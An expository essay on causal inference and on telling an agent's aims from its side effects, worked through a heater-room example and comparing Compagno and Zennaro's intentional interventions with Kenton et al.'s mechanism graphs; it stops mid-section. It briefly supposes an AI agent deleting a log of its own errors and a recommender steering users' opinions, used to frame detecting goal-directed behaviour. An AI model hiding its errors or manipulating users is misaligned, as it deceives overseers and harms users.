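# Can causal identification tell what an AI agent's action was aimed at?

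## Causal effects, aims and side effects

Causal identification is the study of when researchers can work out an action's effects from data collected without an experiment. Medicine, economics and the social sciences rely on it heavily because experiments in those fields are often expensive or impossible. Its main tool is the do-calculus, three rules of inference that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995. Researchers can use these rules to answer questions of the form "what would happen if someone did this?" What the person was aiming at is a separate question, because any action has many effects and people usually act for the sake of very few of them.

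Someone comes home to a cold house and switches on the heater. The room warms up and the electricity bill rises. Switching on the heater caused both effects, but most people would readily say that the person was aiming for the warmth and not the higher bill. It is harder to explain what makes that true, and what evidence would show it to an observer who didn't already know what people want from heaters.

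An AI agent acts through a policy, a rule (usually a trained network) that maps what the agent observes to what it does, and nobody can read its aims directly off the network. Suppose an agent frees disk space by deleting a log of its own errors. The free space and the missing log are both effects of the deletion. In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) want to use data to answer questions about which effects an agent aimed at. They call these teleological questions, meaning questions about ends, and start from the same models that Pearl's calculus uses.

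### The room as a causal model

The heater room is a toy example from *Final models* (Compagno, 2023). It has four variables: the weather W (0 bad, 1 good), the heater H (0 off, 1 on), the temperature T (0 cold, 1 warm, 2 hot) and the bill B (0 cheap, 1 expensive). The causal graph has three arrows: W → T, H → T and H → B. Each effect is the sum of its causes, so T = W + H and B = H. The room therefore has only four possible states.

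| Weather W | Heater H | Temperature T | Bill B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bad) | 0 (off) | 0 (cold) | 0 (cheap) |
| 1 (good) | 0 (off) | 1 (warm) | 0 (cheap) |
| 0 (bad) | 1 (on) | 1 (warm) | 1 (expensive) |
| 1 (good) | 1 (on) | 2 (hot) | 1 (expensive) |

The model rules out 20 of the 24 conceivable combinations of values, and a single cold room with the heater on would refute it.

This is a small structural causal model. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines such a model in general by four parts: a set of background variables U for everything outside the model, a set of observed variables V, a function that computes each observed variable from its direct causes and the background, and a probability distribution over U. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the model's graph. In the models here, following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.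 In a more realistic room, a noise term (a draughty window, an open door) would also affect the temperature, and the functions would then give probabilities instead of the toy model's certain values.

A path through a graph can have three shapes at each variable it passes. In a chain, each variable causes the next, as in H → T → comfort of a guest. In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause, as in T ← H → B. In a collider, it is a common effect, as in W → T ← H. Chains and forks carry correlation until the researcher holds the middle variable fixed. For example, on days when the heater is on, a hot room gives no further information about the bill. A collider carries correlation only when the researcher does hold the middle variable fixed. Weather and heater are independent in the table above, but among the rows with a warm room, bad weather always goes with the heater on and good weather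 with the heater off.

Pearl calls this d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or if it contains a collider and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every distribution that fits the graph.

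### Seeing and doing

We now add an arrow from weather to heater. Either a frost sensor wired to the switch or an occupant who looks out of the window would justify the arrow, and the graph is the same in both cases. Weather is now a confounder, a common cause of the heater and the temperature. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the room is either warm or not, and that bad and good weather are equally likely.

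| Weather | Chance that the heater is on | Chance of a warm room, heater on | Chance of a warm room, heater off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Good | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

Comparing the days with the heater on to the days with it off understates the heater's effect, because the heater runs mostly on days when the room would otherwise be cold. The room is warm on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.75 of the days with the heater on, four fifths of which have bad weather. It is warm on 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66 of the days with the heater off, four fifths of which have good weather. The difference is only nine percentage points.

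Pearl's do-operator expresses the fair comparison. The intervention do(H = 1) replaces the function that normally sets the heater with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into H. P(warm | do(H = 1)) is then the probability of a warm room in the altered model, whereas P(warm | H = 1) is the share of days with a warm room among the days when the heater happened to be on.

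The trouble in the raw comparison came through a back-door path, an unblocked path that leaves the heater against an arrow: H ← W → T. Holding the weather fixed blocks it. So the researcher takes the chance of warmth within each kind of weather and averages using how often that weather occurs in general, not how often it occurs on days with the heater on:

P(warm | do(H = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.825

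P(warm | do(H = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45

The heater raises the chance of a warm room by 37.5 points, about four times the difference in the raw records. The researcher found this without an experiment, but needed the graph, a record of the weather, and days with the heater on and days with it off in each kind of weather.

The last requirement, as Shpitser and Pearl (2012) state it in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, is that the action must have a positive probability whatever values its direct causes take. Very regular behaviour therefore makes effects harder to estimate. If an occupant ran the heater on every bad day and never on a good one, there would be no record of a good day with the heater on, and the figure 0.95 would have to come from another source.

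### When the data settle an effect

The word for what just succeeded is identifiability. Call a model fully specified when it includes every function and the distribution of the background variables. Pearl defines the term by comparing such models in pairs. Take a causal query Q and a list of assumptions A. The query is identifiable under A when every pair M₁ and M₂ that meets the assumptions also meets this condition:

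P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

Here P(M) is the distribution of observed data that the model M generates. If two models satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution, they must give the same answer.

To prove that a query is *not* identifiable, it is therefore enough to find two models that produce the same data but give different answers. We can find such a pair for the heater room if the weather is unrecorded. In the original model, the heater is on half the time, and the room is warm on 0.75 of the days with the heater on and 0.66 of the others. The true chance of warmth is 0.825 if we set the heater on and 0.45 if we set it off. In the rival model, the weather influences nothing, the heater is on at random half the time, and the chance of warmth is 0.75 with it on and 0.66 with it off. (The rival fits the same graph, because an arrow stands for a possible influence.)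 The heater's effect is about four times as large in the original model as in the rival, but both models produce the same pattern of heater and temperature records, so collecting more of these records would not show which is right.

Searching for such pairs by hand is tedious in larger graphs, and the do-calculus is meant to avoid that. Let X, Y, Z and C be separate sets of variables, where C is the context of the researcher's question. The rules, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus*, allow three substitutions.

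1. Adding or dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, c) = P(y | do(x), c), if X and C together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. In the room: once someone has set the heater by hand, the weather gives no information about the bill.
2. Exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), c) = P(y | do(x), z, c), if X and C together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z. In the room: among days of bad weather, seeing the heater on and putting it on go with the same chance of warmth.
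3. Adding or dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), c) = P(y | do(x), c), if X and C together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into those members of Z that have no descendant in C (descendants as they stand once the arrows into X are gone). In the room: switching on the heater does not change the weather.

The weather adjustment can be derived in a few steps. By ordinary probability, P(warm | do(H = 1)) is the sum, over the two kinds of weather, of P(warm | do(H = 1), weather) times P(weather | do(H = 1)). Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(warm | H = 1, weather), and rule 3 turns the second into P(weather). Neither factor now contains a do, and both can be calculated from the records.

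Pearl conjectured that these rules suffice, and two pairs of researchers proved it independently in 2006. Shpitser and Pearl gave one proof and extended it to effects within a given context. The other proof is in Huang and Valtorta (2012), *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. (Both are 2006 conference papers that went online in 2012.) Completeness means that whenever the graph and the observational data determine a causal effect, some sequence of the rules, together with ordinary probability, reduces that effect to an expression without do. If no sequence does, the effect is not identifiable. Huang and Valtorta also noticed that rule 1 is redundant, since rule 2 followed by rule 3 achieves the same thing.

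Shpitser and Pearl characterised the graphs in which identification fails. These graphs contain a structure they named a hedge, which consists of two nested groups of variables. Hidden common causes link the variables within each group, and both groups lead into the same final variables. The larger group includes something the researcher intervenes on, and the smaller does not. A heater and the temperature, with the weather unrecorded, form about the smallest possible hedge.

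These theorems cover a single full observational dataset and some combinations of experiments, but not every mixture of data. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, gave the general definition of completeness that the field had lacked and confirmed the 2006 results under it. They then found a case where the rules of do-calculus fail. A hidden cause links X and Z, X influences A, and Z influences D. The researcher has three separate tables (X with Z, X with D, and Z with A) and wants the joint distribution of A and D, which were never recorded together. The tables determine this distribution, but computing it requires solving a system of linear equations that may have infinitely many solutions, any of which gives the right answer. No single formula made of sums, products and quotients is correct in every case, and a do-calculus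 derivation can only produce formulas of that kind. So when the data come from separate, partial datasets, a failed derivation no longer proves that the data leave the effect undetermined.

### Two senses of "why"

The discussion so far concerns what the heater does. The question of why it is on can be answered in two different ways. "The frost sensor tripped" gives a cause, and "to get the room warm" gives an end. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built a theory of action on this difference in *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a certain sense, where a positive answer gives a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause of what the person did, but no reason for doing it.

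The question can also fail to apply because the agent did not know what they were doing. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines a man who sprays his lawn with grass killer, believing it is weed killer. He can say that he is spraying the lawn to kill the weeds. But he has no reason to give for spraying grass killer on it, and would be appalled to learn that he was. The same movements are intentional under the description "spraying the lawn" but not under "spraying grass killer on the lawn".

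Reasons for acting come in series, as in Anscombe's example of a man who moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which fills a house's water supply, which poisons the people inside. If he means to poison them, he does each of these things with the intention of doing the next. Here, an aim is any effect that the agent acted in order to bring about, whether as an end or as a means to one, so every intended effect in such a series is an aim. Someone who heats a room to stop the pipes from freezing aims both to warm the room and to protect the pipes.

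Everything else the action brings about is a side effect. Side effects differ in whether the agent foresees them and whether it cares about them. The occupant foresees the bill and would rather not have it, so the bill is an accepted cost. The hum of the heater is just as foreseeable, but the occupant may not care about it. If the dry air cracks a guitar on the wall, that may be an effect nobody thought of. No agent could think of every effect of its action. Compagno (2024) points out in *A Counterfactual View of Intention* that Gavrilo Princip could not have known that the war he set off would end with the Treaty of Versailles.

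The main difficulty is telling an aim from a side effect the agent accepts, because the agent may foresee both. Compagno notes that smokers know smoking damages their lungs but do not smoke in order to damage them. The agent's own account does not settle the question either. In one version of Anscombe's example, a man pumping water knows it is poisoned and says he didn't care about that, he was only doing his job. He gives no reason for poisoning anyone, but Anscombe goes on to ask whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. The distinction matters partly for moral reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intention is central to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that an agent may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to aim at.

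### Why effect queries treat aims and side effects alike

The do-calculus can establish that an action has a given effect, but it cannot distinguish aims from side effects. Establishing the effect is still necessary, because an action achieves an aim only by causing it. In the room example, the chance of warmth is 0.825 under do(H = 1) and 0.45 under do(H = 0), and the chance of an expensive bill is 1 and 0 respectively. Both queries are identifiable and both answers are correct. The heater raises the chance of an expensive bill by 100 percentage points and the chance of warmth by 37.5, so anyone who took the largest effect for the aim would wrongly identify the expensive bill as the aim.

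The reason for the failure shows in the algebra. With the arrow from weather to heater in place, the joint distribution of the four variables is a product of four factors:

P(w, h, t, b) = P(w) × P(h | w) × P(t | w, h) × P(b | h).

An intervention on the heater removes the factor P(h | w) and keeps the others. That factor describes how the heater came to be on or off, and it is the only one through which a person's reasons could have affected the data. The calculus removes it to get an unbiased estimate of the heater's effect, so an effect query, by construction, contains nothing about why anyone chose the setting.

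Even if the researcher keeps the factor and looks at it, it may not reveal the aim. Two different houses could fit the table of probabilities above. In one, the occupant runs the heater to be warm. In the other, a lodger with a grudge runs it to inflate the landlord's bill, and he does so mostly in bad weather because that is when he is at home. The graph, functions and probabilities are the same in both houses, so every effect query has the same answer. This is worse than ordinary non-identifiability. When the weather went unrecorded, a better record would have solved the problem. Here the researcher can know every function and probability in the model and still not know the aim, because the model does not determine it.

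Even perfect knowledge of an action's effects does not show which ones the agent wanted, because the effects occur together. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the "fundamental problem" of teleological inference.

One reply is that the model is too small, and that adding a variable for what the occupant wants, with an arrow from it to the heater, would put the reason in the graph like any other cause. The philosopher Donald Davidson held roughly this view, that to act for a reason is for one's beliefs and desires to cause the action in the right way. Anscombe denied that reasons are causes, but Singh reports that Davidson's view has since become the orthodoxy. Compagno and Zennaro object to the extra variable on formal grounds. It would depend on the temperature and influence the heater, which itself sets the temperature, so the graph would contain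 a loop. This objection works against a variable that depends on the temperature the heater produces, but not against a desire the occupant formed beforehand about a future temperature. Compagno and Zennaro also allow that a model with explicit time steps avoids the loop, though it requires observing the system more than once.

Davidson may well be right, but the difficulty would remain. The calculus could compute the effect of wanting warmth on heater use if someone had measured that desire, which an observer of the two houses has not done. To label the new variable "wants warmth" rather than "wants a large bill", the researcher must already know which effect the occupant wanted.

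The occupant and the lodger differ in how each would act if the effects were different. If the neighbours' heating kept the room warm for free, the occupant would leave the heater off, while the lodger would still turn it on. If the landlord moved to a flat rate, the lodger would lose interest instead. Anscombe had seen the connection: a person who does one thing so that another will happen cannot also grant that the other won't happen if they do it. These are questions about how an action depends on its effects. In the causal graph of the room, the heater is upstream of the temperature, so rule 3 yields P(H = 1 | do(warm)) = P(H = 1), which means that if the room is made warm by other means, the heater goes on just as often as before. This is correct if a frost sensor controls the heater, but false if the heater is controlled by an occupant who can feel that the room is already warm. To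 represent the occupant, the model needs some way to express that the action depends on one of its own effects. Compagno attempts this in the final models, where the analyst marks one variable as an action and some of its effects as intended.

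## Writing a goal hypothesis as a reversed arrow

Pearl says metaphorically that an effect "listens to" its causes, meaning that its value depends on theirs. Compagno extends the metaphor by saying that actions listen to some of their effects. On this view, the occupant's act of switching on the heater listens to the temperature, and the lodger's listens to the bill. Causal graphs already represent listening with an arrow, so a goal hypothesis (a claim that someone did a named thing to bring about a named effect) can be drawn as an arrow from the effect back to the action.

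### Building a final model

The procedure that Compagno set out in 2023 has four steps.

1. Assume a causal model that is correct as far as anyone knows. For the heater room, this is W → T ← H → B.
2. Choose the variable to treat as an action, here H, and relabel it do(H).
3. Delete every arrow into that variable. The basic room has none, but if the weather influenced the heater, that arrow would go.
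4. Choose the effects that the agent supposedly intended, from among those the action has in the causal model, and reverse the arrow to each. If the hypothesis is that the occupant wants warmth, H → T becomes T → do(H), while H → B stays as it is.

The result is a final model, W → T → do(H) → B, which the analyst then tests against data as they would a causal graph.

The third step makes the same cut as Pearl's interventions, but Compagno uses it to set aside an action's causes while he asks what the action was for. He doesn't think that people act without causes. We can explain why people smoke by looking at their parents and friends, or at the pleasure they get from smoking, and Compagno treats these as two descriptions of the same behaviour. The analyst picks one, and cannot confirm from the final 2023 model that the variable chosen in step 2 really was an action.

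The reversed arrow can be misread to mean that the later warmth caused the earlier flick of the switch. Compagno rejects this: "Cooked noodles do not turn the stove on." The stove still heats the water. The act of turning on the stove, written do(stove), depends on the noodles, and the cook performs it because they expect the stove to heat the water.

By 2024, Compagno was tagging variables instead of reversing arrows. In one example, oxygen and wood cause a fire, which causes heat and light. To express the hypothesis that people light fires for the heat, he tags the fire with "do" and the heat with "want". The tags stand for the counterfactual that if the agent did not want the heat, they would not light the fire. Every arrow keeps its causal direction, so the graph doesn't suggest backward causation. But while the reversed arrow implies new independences, one of which is false, the tags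 imply none that could be checked against data, because d-separation depends only on arrows.

### What the reversed graph gets wrong

The final model for warmth contains the chain W → T → do(H), so weather and heater should be correlated, although they are independent in the original room. Compagno derives this from the graph and supports it by listing the states each goal permits. An occupant who wants the room exactly warm (T = 1) permits only two of the four states: bad weather with the heater on, and good weather with it off. One who wants the room never to be hot also permits a cold room in bad weather, and one who wants it never to be cold also permits a hot room in good weather. As long as every permitted state sometimes occurs, the heater is on more often in bad weather under all three goals. If the aim were the bill, the reversed arrow would be B → do(H). Temperature would remain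 a collider, so weather and heater would remain independent.

A chain has a second implication, which Compagno does not draw. It carries correlation only until the researcher holds the middle variable fixed, so W → T → do(H) implies that weather and heater are independent once the temperature is known. Suppose the occupant always gets the room exactly warm. Since T = W + H, it follows that H = 1 − W, and therefore

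P(H = 1 | W = 0, T = 1) = 1 and P(H = 1 | W = 1, T = 1) = 0.

Among warm days, the weather still determines exactly whether the heater is on, even though the graph implies that the two are independent among those days.

The other two goals have the same problem. The equation T = W + H holds whatever the occupant wants, so the temperature and the weather always determine the heater's contribution, H = T − W. This is how a collider behaves. Temperature is still a collider in the room, even with the arrow reversed in the diagram, because the heater still warms the room. Compagno himself correctly identified the problem in a 2024 footnote, where he wrote that people who keep a room at a constant temperature "control for a collider" and so create a dependence between the season and the heaters. That can't be true in a graph where temperature is the middle of a chain.

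The reversed graph would still fail if we gave up Faithfulness, the common assumption that causal connections in the graph appear as correlations in the data. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that control systems, which hold a variable constant against disturbances, break this assumption. In the room held at T = 1, for example, weather and heater both cause the temperature, but the temperature never varies and so correlates with neither. Weather and heater correlate perfectly, although they are connected only through the temperature. Giving up Faithfulness would account for missing correlations, but the reversed graph fails because it implies independence where there is a correlation.

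In the 2023 graph, T stands for two temperatures, the one that prompts the action and the one that results from it. If T were only the first, the temperature the room would have had with the heater off, then T = W and H = 1 − T, and everything the chain implies would be true. But the thermometer on the wall records the temperature that results from the action.

### Two copies of the room

Compagno and Zennaro give each temperature its own variable. They call their operator, do*(X* = f(y)), an intentional intervention. It takes a causal model, an action variable X, a variable Y that X affects, and a function f, and it works in two steps.

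First, we copy every observed variable along with its function, and mark the copies with a star. Both sets share the same background variables, such as the weather and draughts. This step also updates the distribution of the background variables on the value Y = y. Second, we replace the function that would have set X* with f(y), where y is the value of Y in the *unstarred* copy. The result is a structural final model. The unstarred copy represents what would have happened without the agent's intervention. The starred copy represents what did happen, and is the only one we can observe.

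Pearl's method for counterfactuals also joins two copies of a model, but in his method the researcher observes the original and imagines an intervention in the other. In this construction, the intervention is real and the undisturbed world is imaginary. The copies share a background only if the agent acts before the background changes. That condition would fail if, for example, the weather turned before the occupant reached the switch. The construction also assumes that the agent knows the causal graph.

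In the heater room, the model now contains T → H* and also H* → T* ← W*. The weather and heater in the data are connected by the path H* ← T ← W ← U_W → W*, where U_W is the background variable that sets the weather in both copies. The path is open, so the model correctly implies that they are dependent. Holding the recorded temperature T* fixed doesn't block it, so the false independence is gone. A true one replaces it: given T, the temperature without the agent, H* and W* are independent. But nobody observes T. (An appendix to the paper lists H* and W* as independent in this graph even without T. This must be a slip, because one of the paper's own proofs relies on the open path.)

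Compagno and Zennaro argue that the weather affects the action only through T, so there is no need for a direct arrow from the weather to the heater. People do look out of the window before they turn on the heating, but only to estimate how warm the room would be. Someone who expects to be cold will turn on the heater even if the sun is shining.

The new graph has no loops. Neither copy contains one, since the original model has none and the intervention only removes arrows within the starred copy. The arrow from Y to X* runs from the unstarred copy to the starred one, and no arrow runs the other way, so no loop can pass through both copies.

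Ordinary interventions are a special case of do*. If the agent listens to nothing and f is a constant x, do* reduces to do(X = x), as when an experimenter sets the heater without regard to the room. If Y is X itself and f is constant, the construction matches Pearl's for counterfactuals, provided we swap back which copy counts as real. These results show that do* extends the existing notation consistently, but they are not evidence that it captures intention, because in both cases f is constant and the action depends on nothing.

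The paper's own simulation shows a difficulty. Without the agent, separate fair coin flips decide the weather and whether the heater is on. The agent switches the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold, and off if not. If we ignore a negligible noise term, there are four equally likely cases.

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Temperature without the agent (T) | Heater with the agent (H*) | Temperature with the agent (T*) |
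|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | Cold | On | Warm |
| Bad | On | Warm | Off | Cold |
| Good | Off | Warm | Off | Warm |
| Good | On | Hot | Off | Warm |

In the second case, the agent foresees a warm room, concludes that it needs no heat, and switches off the heater that would have warmed it, so the room ends up cold. A better choice of f would not help an agent who wants the room exactly warm, because f depends only on T, and T is the same in the second and third cases, which need opposite settings. If the heater never came on by itself, the second and fourth cases would disappear and the rule would always work. The construction therefore suits actions with a natural default, where "without the agent" means that nobody touches the switch.

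### Seven requirements for a model of intention

Compagno and Zennaro argue for their construction from seven requirements.

1. Causal grounding: an operator turns a model without the agent into one with the agent, so that researchers can test the first model separately and apply different interventions to it.
2. State-awareness: the model makes explicit which state the agent responds to.
3. Goal-directedness: the model makes explicit which state the agent is trying to reach.
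4. Explaining data: the model accounts for correlations that the causal model leaves unexplained.
5. Discriminating intentions: the model helps to separate intended effects from the rest.
6. Acyclicity: the graph has no loops.
7. Time-agnosticism: the model works on data with no time dimension.

They then compare their approach with three ways of putting the intention into an ordinary causal model.

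| Where the intention goes | Requirements it fails, according to Compagno and Zennaro |
|---|---|
| Into a background variable | 1 to 5 |
| Into a new variable in the graph | 1 and 6 |
| Into a graph with time steps | 1 and 7 |
| Into a structural final model | None |

A modeller could try to represent the intention as background noise by adjusting the heater's noise term until the heater is on as often as the weather is bad. The heater would then be on for the right number of days, but just as often in good weather as in bad. If the modeller also let the noise terms of the heater and the weather correlate, the heater would be on when the weather is bad, but the correlation would not show what the agent wanted.

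Adding a variable for the intention explains the data, but it creates the loop that Compagno and Zennaro object to. They add that the agent has become one more mechanism in the system, so the model no longer distinguishes a room with an agent in it from one without. Adding time steps removes the loop, but the agent's policy is still a fixed part of the model.

These objections vary in strength. A desire formed beforehand creates no loop, and the repeated measurements that time steps require add work but don't make the model wrong. The remaining objection is that all three alternatives lack causal grounding. But to meet that requirement, an alternative needs "an operator relating an unintervened causal model and an intervened one", which nearly describes do* itself. An ordinary causal model could serve the same purpose with a variable for whether the agent is present.

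The structural final model is closer to an ordinary causal model than the table suggests. In 2023, Compagno considered a graph that runs from the weather to an earlier temperature, then to the intention, the heater and a later temperature. This graph supports the statement that the agent would have left the heater off if she had liked the temperature, because the heater stays off when the earlier temperature is set to warm. Compagno rejected the graph, arguing that it could not support this statement. The structural final model has nearly the same shape, but it replaces the earlier temperature with the temperature without the agent and has no separate variable for the intention. Researchers then don't need time-stamped data, but nobody can measure the temperature without the agent, whereas someone could have measured the earlier temperature.

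The structural final model also has trouble with the third requirement. In their appendix, Compagno and Zennaro describe goal-directedness as maximising the probability of some target state, but the definition of do* requires only that the action be some function of what Y would have been. A heater wired to come on when the room would be *hot* also satisfies it. Compagno and Zennaro leave this function, f, unrestricted on purpose, to allow for biased or irrational agents. But the functions in their two simulations respond to Y in opposite ways. In the heater room, the agent acts when the warmth would be missing. In the smoking simulation, the agent smokes when its pleasure in the copy without the agent is above a threshold, so it acts when the effect would already be there. The arrow from Y to X* therefore shows only that the action responds to Y. The reader has to judge from the shape of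 f whether the agent acted *in order to* bring about Y.

### An arrow from a mechanism to a policy

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) also draw an arrow from effects back to actions, but attach it differently. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is also optimal for stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

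They express this by adding a second layer to the graph. Each ordinary variable gets a mechanism variable, which fixes how that variable depends on its direct causes. In the heater room, mech(T) is the way the temperature depends on the weather and the heater, mech(B) is the electricity tariff, and mech(H) is the policy, the rule by which someone operates the heater. Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. Agents violate this assumption, and arrows between mechanisms show which ones depend on which.

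The main example is a mouse on three squares in a row, starting in the middle. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two chances change places, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. So there is an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's policy. There is another from the mechanism for the mouse's position, because a floor that usually sent the mouse the wrong way would also change its choice.

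The cause still comes before the effect, because the odds of finding cheese on the right were already in place before the current round, and the mouse learned from earlier rounds. To change a mechanism, the experimenter alters it in every round and measures the policy once learning has settled. If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single later round, the mouse has no chance to adapt. Kenton and colleagues allow loops among the mechanisms, since two players may each adapt to the other's policy, but the ordinary variables must form a graph without loops.

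The occupant's and the lodger's houses are identical as ordinary causal models but differ in the larger graph. Only the occupant's house has an arrow from mech(T) to mech(H), because someone who heats for warmth would give up the habit if the heater stopped warming the room. The goal question then becomes the ordinary causal question of whether P(mech(H) | do(mech(T) = m)) varies with m. We can't answer it from records of a single house where the heater has always worked in the same way, because mech(T) never varied, but a suitable experiment would supply the missing data.

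An arrow from mech(B) would distinguish the houses less clearly, because an occupant who merely puts up with the bill would also change their habits if the tariff changed. The arrow shows that the agent takes account of an effect, but the *direction* of the response is more informative. Under a flat rate, the occupant would probably heat more, while the lodger would lose interest.

Kenton and colleagues also distinguish what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. They call an arrow between mechanisms terminal if it passes two tests. First, the policy must still respond to changes in the variable's mechanism after the experimenter cuts that variable off from everything downstream. Second, the response must disappear when the experimenter cuts the *decision* off from its own effects. The mouse's arrow from the cheese passes both tests. The arrow from its position fails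 the first, because the mouse would stop responding to the ice if its position no longer affected the cheese, so it wants to be on the right-hand square only as a means.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, the terminal arrows are exactly the links from an agent's decisions to the outcomes it values, reversed. The reversed arrow therefore returns as an ordinary causal arrow, one layer up. The assumptions are strong. Agents must choose the best available policy after every change of mechanism, and must never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to install any mechanism and make the agents aware of it.

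The second layer can show influences that are missing from the ordinary graph. In 2021, Everitt and others proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. The ordinary graph supports this, since no arrow runs from the changed opinions to the predicted clicks. But developers commonly fit such click models to data from past users. If users' opinions shifted differently in response to recommendations, the fitted model and the policy trained on it would also be different. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can interpret such a recommender as influencing its users in a goal-directed way. The case is weaker than the mouse's, because the policy depends on the opinion shift only through the click model, so the dependence disappears if that model is held fixed.

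### Responding to need and responding to consequences

The two readings give different results for thermostats. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, a thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the thermostat as an agent, although they do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the change. Under do*, the thermostat qualifies, because its action is a function of what the temperature would otherwise be. Compagno conceded in 2024 that final models could describe a room's temperature as the intended effect of a thermostat, but argued that analysts should keep such models for behaviour that has no simpler explanation.

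The arrow in a structural final model represents whether the action responds to a *need*, meaning the state Y would be in without the action. The arrow between mechanisms instead represents whether the policy responds to *consequences*, the difference the action makes to Y. Responding to consequences is closer to what makes an effect an aim. For example, a person who heats a room for warmth would stop if they learned the heater was cooling it, even though the need for warmth had grown.

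Consequences also matter when an agent chooses between actions. If the mouse stays in the middle, it gets no cheese, wherever the cheese is. The outcome without its action is the same in every case, so it cannot explain why the mouse goes right rather than left. That depends on what each move would achieve, which f(y) leaves out.

The mechanism reading has its own awkward results. A policy that has stopped learning keeps the same rule even if its consequences change, so Kenton and colleagues hold that a network trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training ends, and that the agent is the training process. Their verdicts also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the occupant wants warmth for comfort, temperature appears as the final goal when the graph omits comfort, but as a means when the graph includes it. This matters little if the question is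 only whether warmth was an aim, since means count as aims too, but it would mislead anyone looking for what the agent ultimately wants.

The larger difference is in the data each reading needs. Kenton and colleagues assume that the researcher can experiment on every variable and every mechanism, which they write "makes the identification question trivial". They leave discovering agents from observational data to future work. Compagno and Zennaro's arrow is less closely tied to aims, but it can leave a trace in ordinary records, such as the correlation between weather and heater, without anyone altering how the heater works.

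## What watching the agent can settle

Suppose an observer has only a list of days, each with its weather, heater setting, temperature and bill. The causal model allows four kinds of day. If the occupant has a goal and always achieves it, some of these kinds never occur. Compagno used this in 2023 to turn five guesses about the occupant's aim into predictions.

| Kind of day | Exactly warm (T = 1) | Never hot (T < 2) | Never cold (T > 0) | Cheap bill (B = 0) | Expensive bill (B = 1) |
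|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather, heater off (cold, cheap) | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Good weather, heater off (warm, cheap) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bad weather, heater on (warm, expensive) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Good weather, heater on (hot, expensive) | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Each "no" is a case where the data could refute a hypothesis. One cold day is enough to rule out the hypotheses that the occupant always gets the room exactly warm, that they never let it get cold, and that they always run up the bill. One sunny day with the heater on rules out the hypotheses that they always get the room exactly warm, that they never let it get hot, and that they always keep the bill low.

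Observation alone cannot always tell these goals apart, because the columns overlap, so Compagno's conclusion that it can is too optimistic. An occupant who only wants to avoid a hot room would accept both of the days that an occupant who wants it exactly warm would accept, plus one more. The second occupant's record can therefore never rule out the first occupant's goal. Likewise, a heater that stays off all year fits a wish for low bills and a dislike of hot rooms equally well.

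To choose between overlapping goals, the observer has to argue from what didn't happen. Suppose an occupant who only wants to avoid heat would run the heater on about half of the bad days, since it makes no difference to their goal. The chance of seeing it on for ten bad days in a row is then 1 in 1,024, so seeing this gives the observer good grounds for preferring "exactly warm". But the observer assumed the figure of one half. If an occupant who only dislikes heat switches the heater on every bad day out of habit, the records will be the same as for one who wants it exactly warm.

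The table can distinguish warmth from the bill as possible aims only because the weather also affects the temperature. On a good day the room is warm without the heater, so only the lodger turns it on. Nothing except the heater affects the bill in this model, so a lodger who wants a large bill leaves the same record as one who enjoys the heater's hum. In general, observational data can distinguish two effects of an action as possible aims only if something besides the action changes at least one of them.

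The table also assumes that the occupant never makes mistakes. If an occupant wants the room exactly warm but once forgets to turn off the heater on a sunny morning, that one day refutes the hypothesis that describes them best. Given enough time, a forgetful person will produce all four kinds of day, which together refute all five hypotheses. With real people or real policies, an observer has to look at frequencies instead.

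### A dependence that the room does not explain

Compagno's earlier models could not show that something was an action at all, and Compagno and Zennaro have since taken up that question. They imagine records of four days on which a room was always warm. On three days the weather was bad and the heater was on, and on the other day the weather was good and the heater was off. They ask whether somebody was operating the heater.

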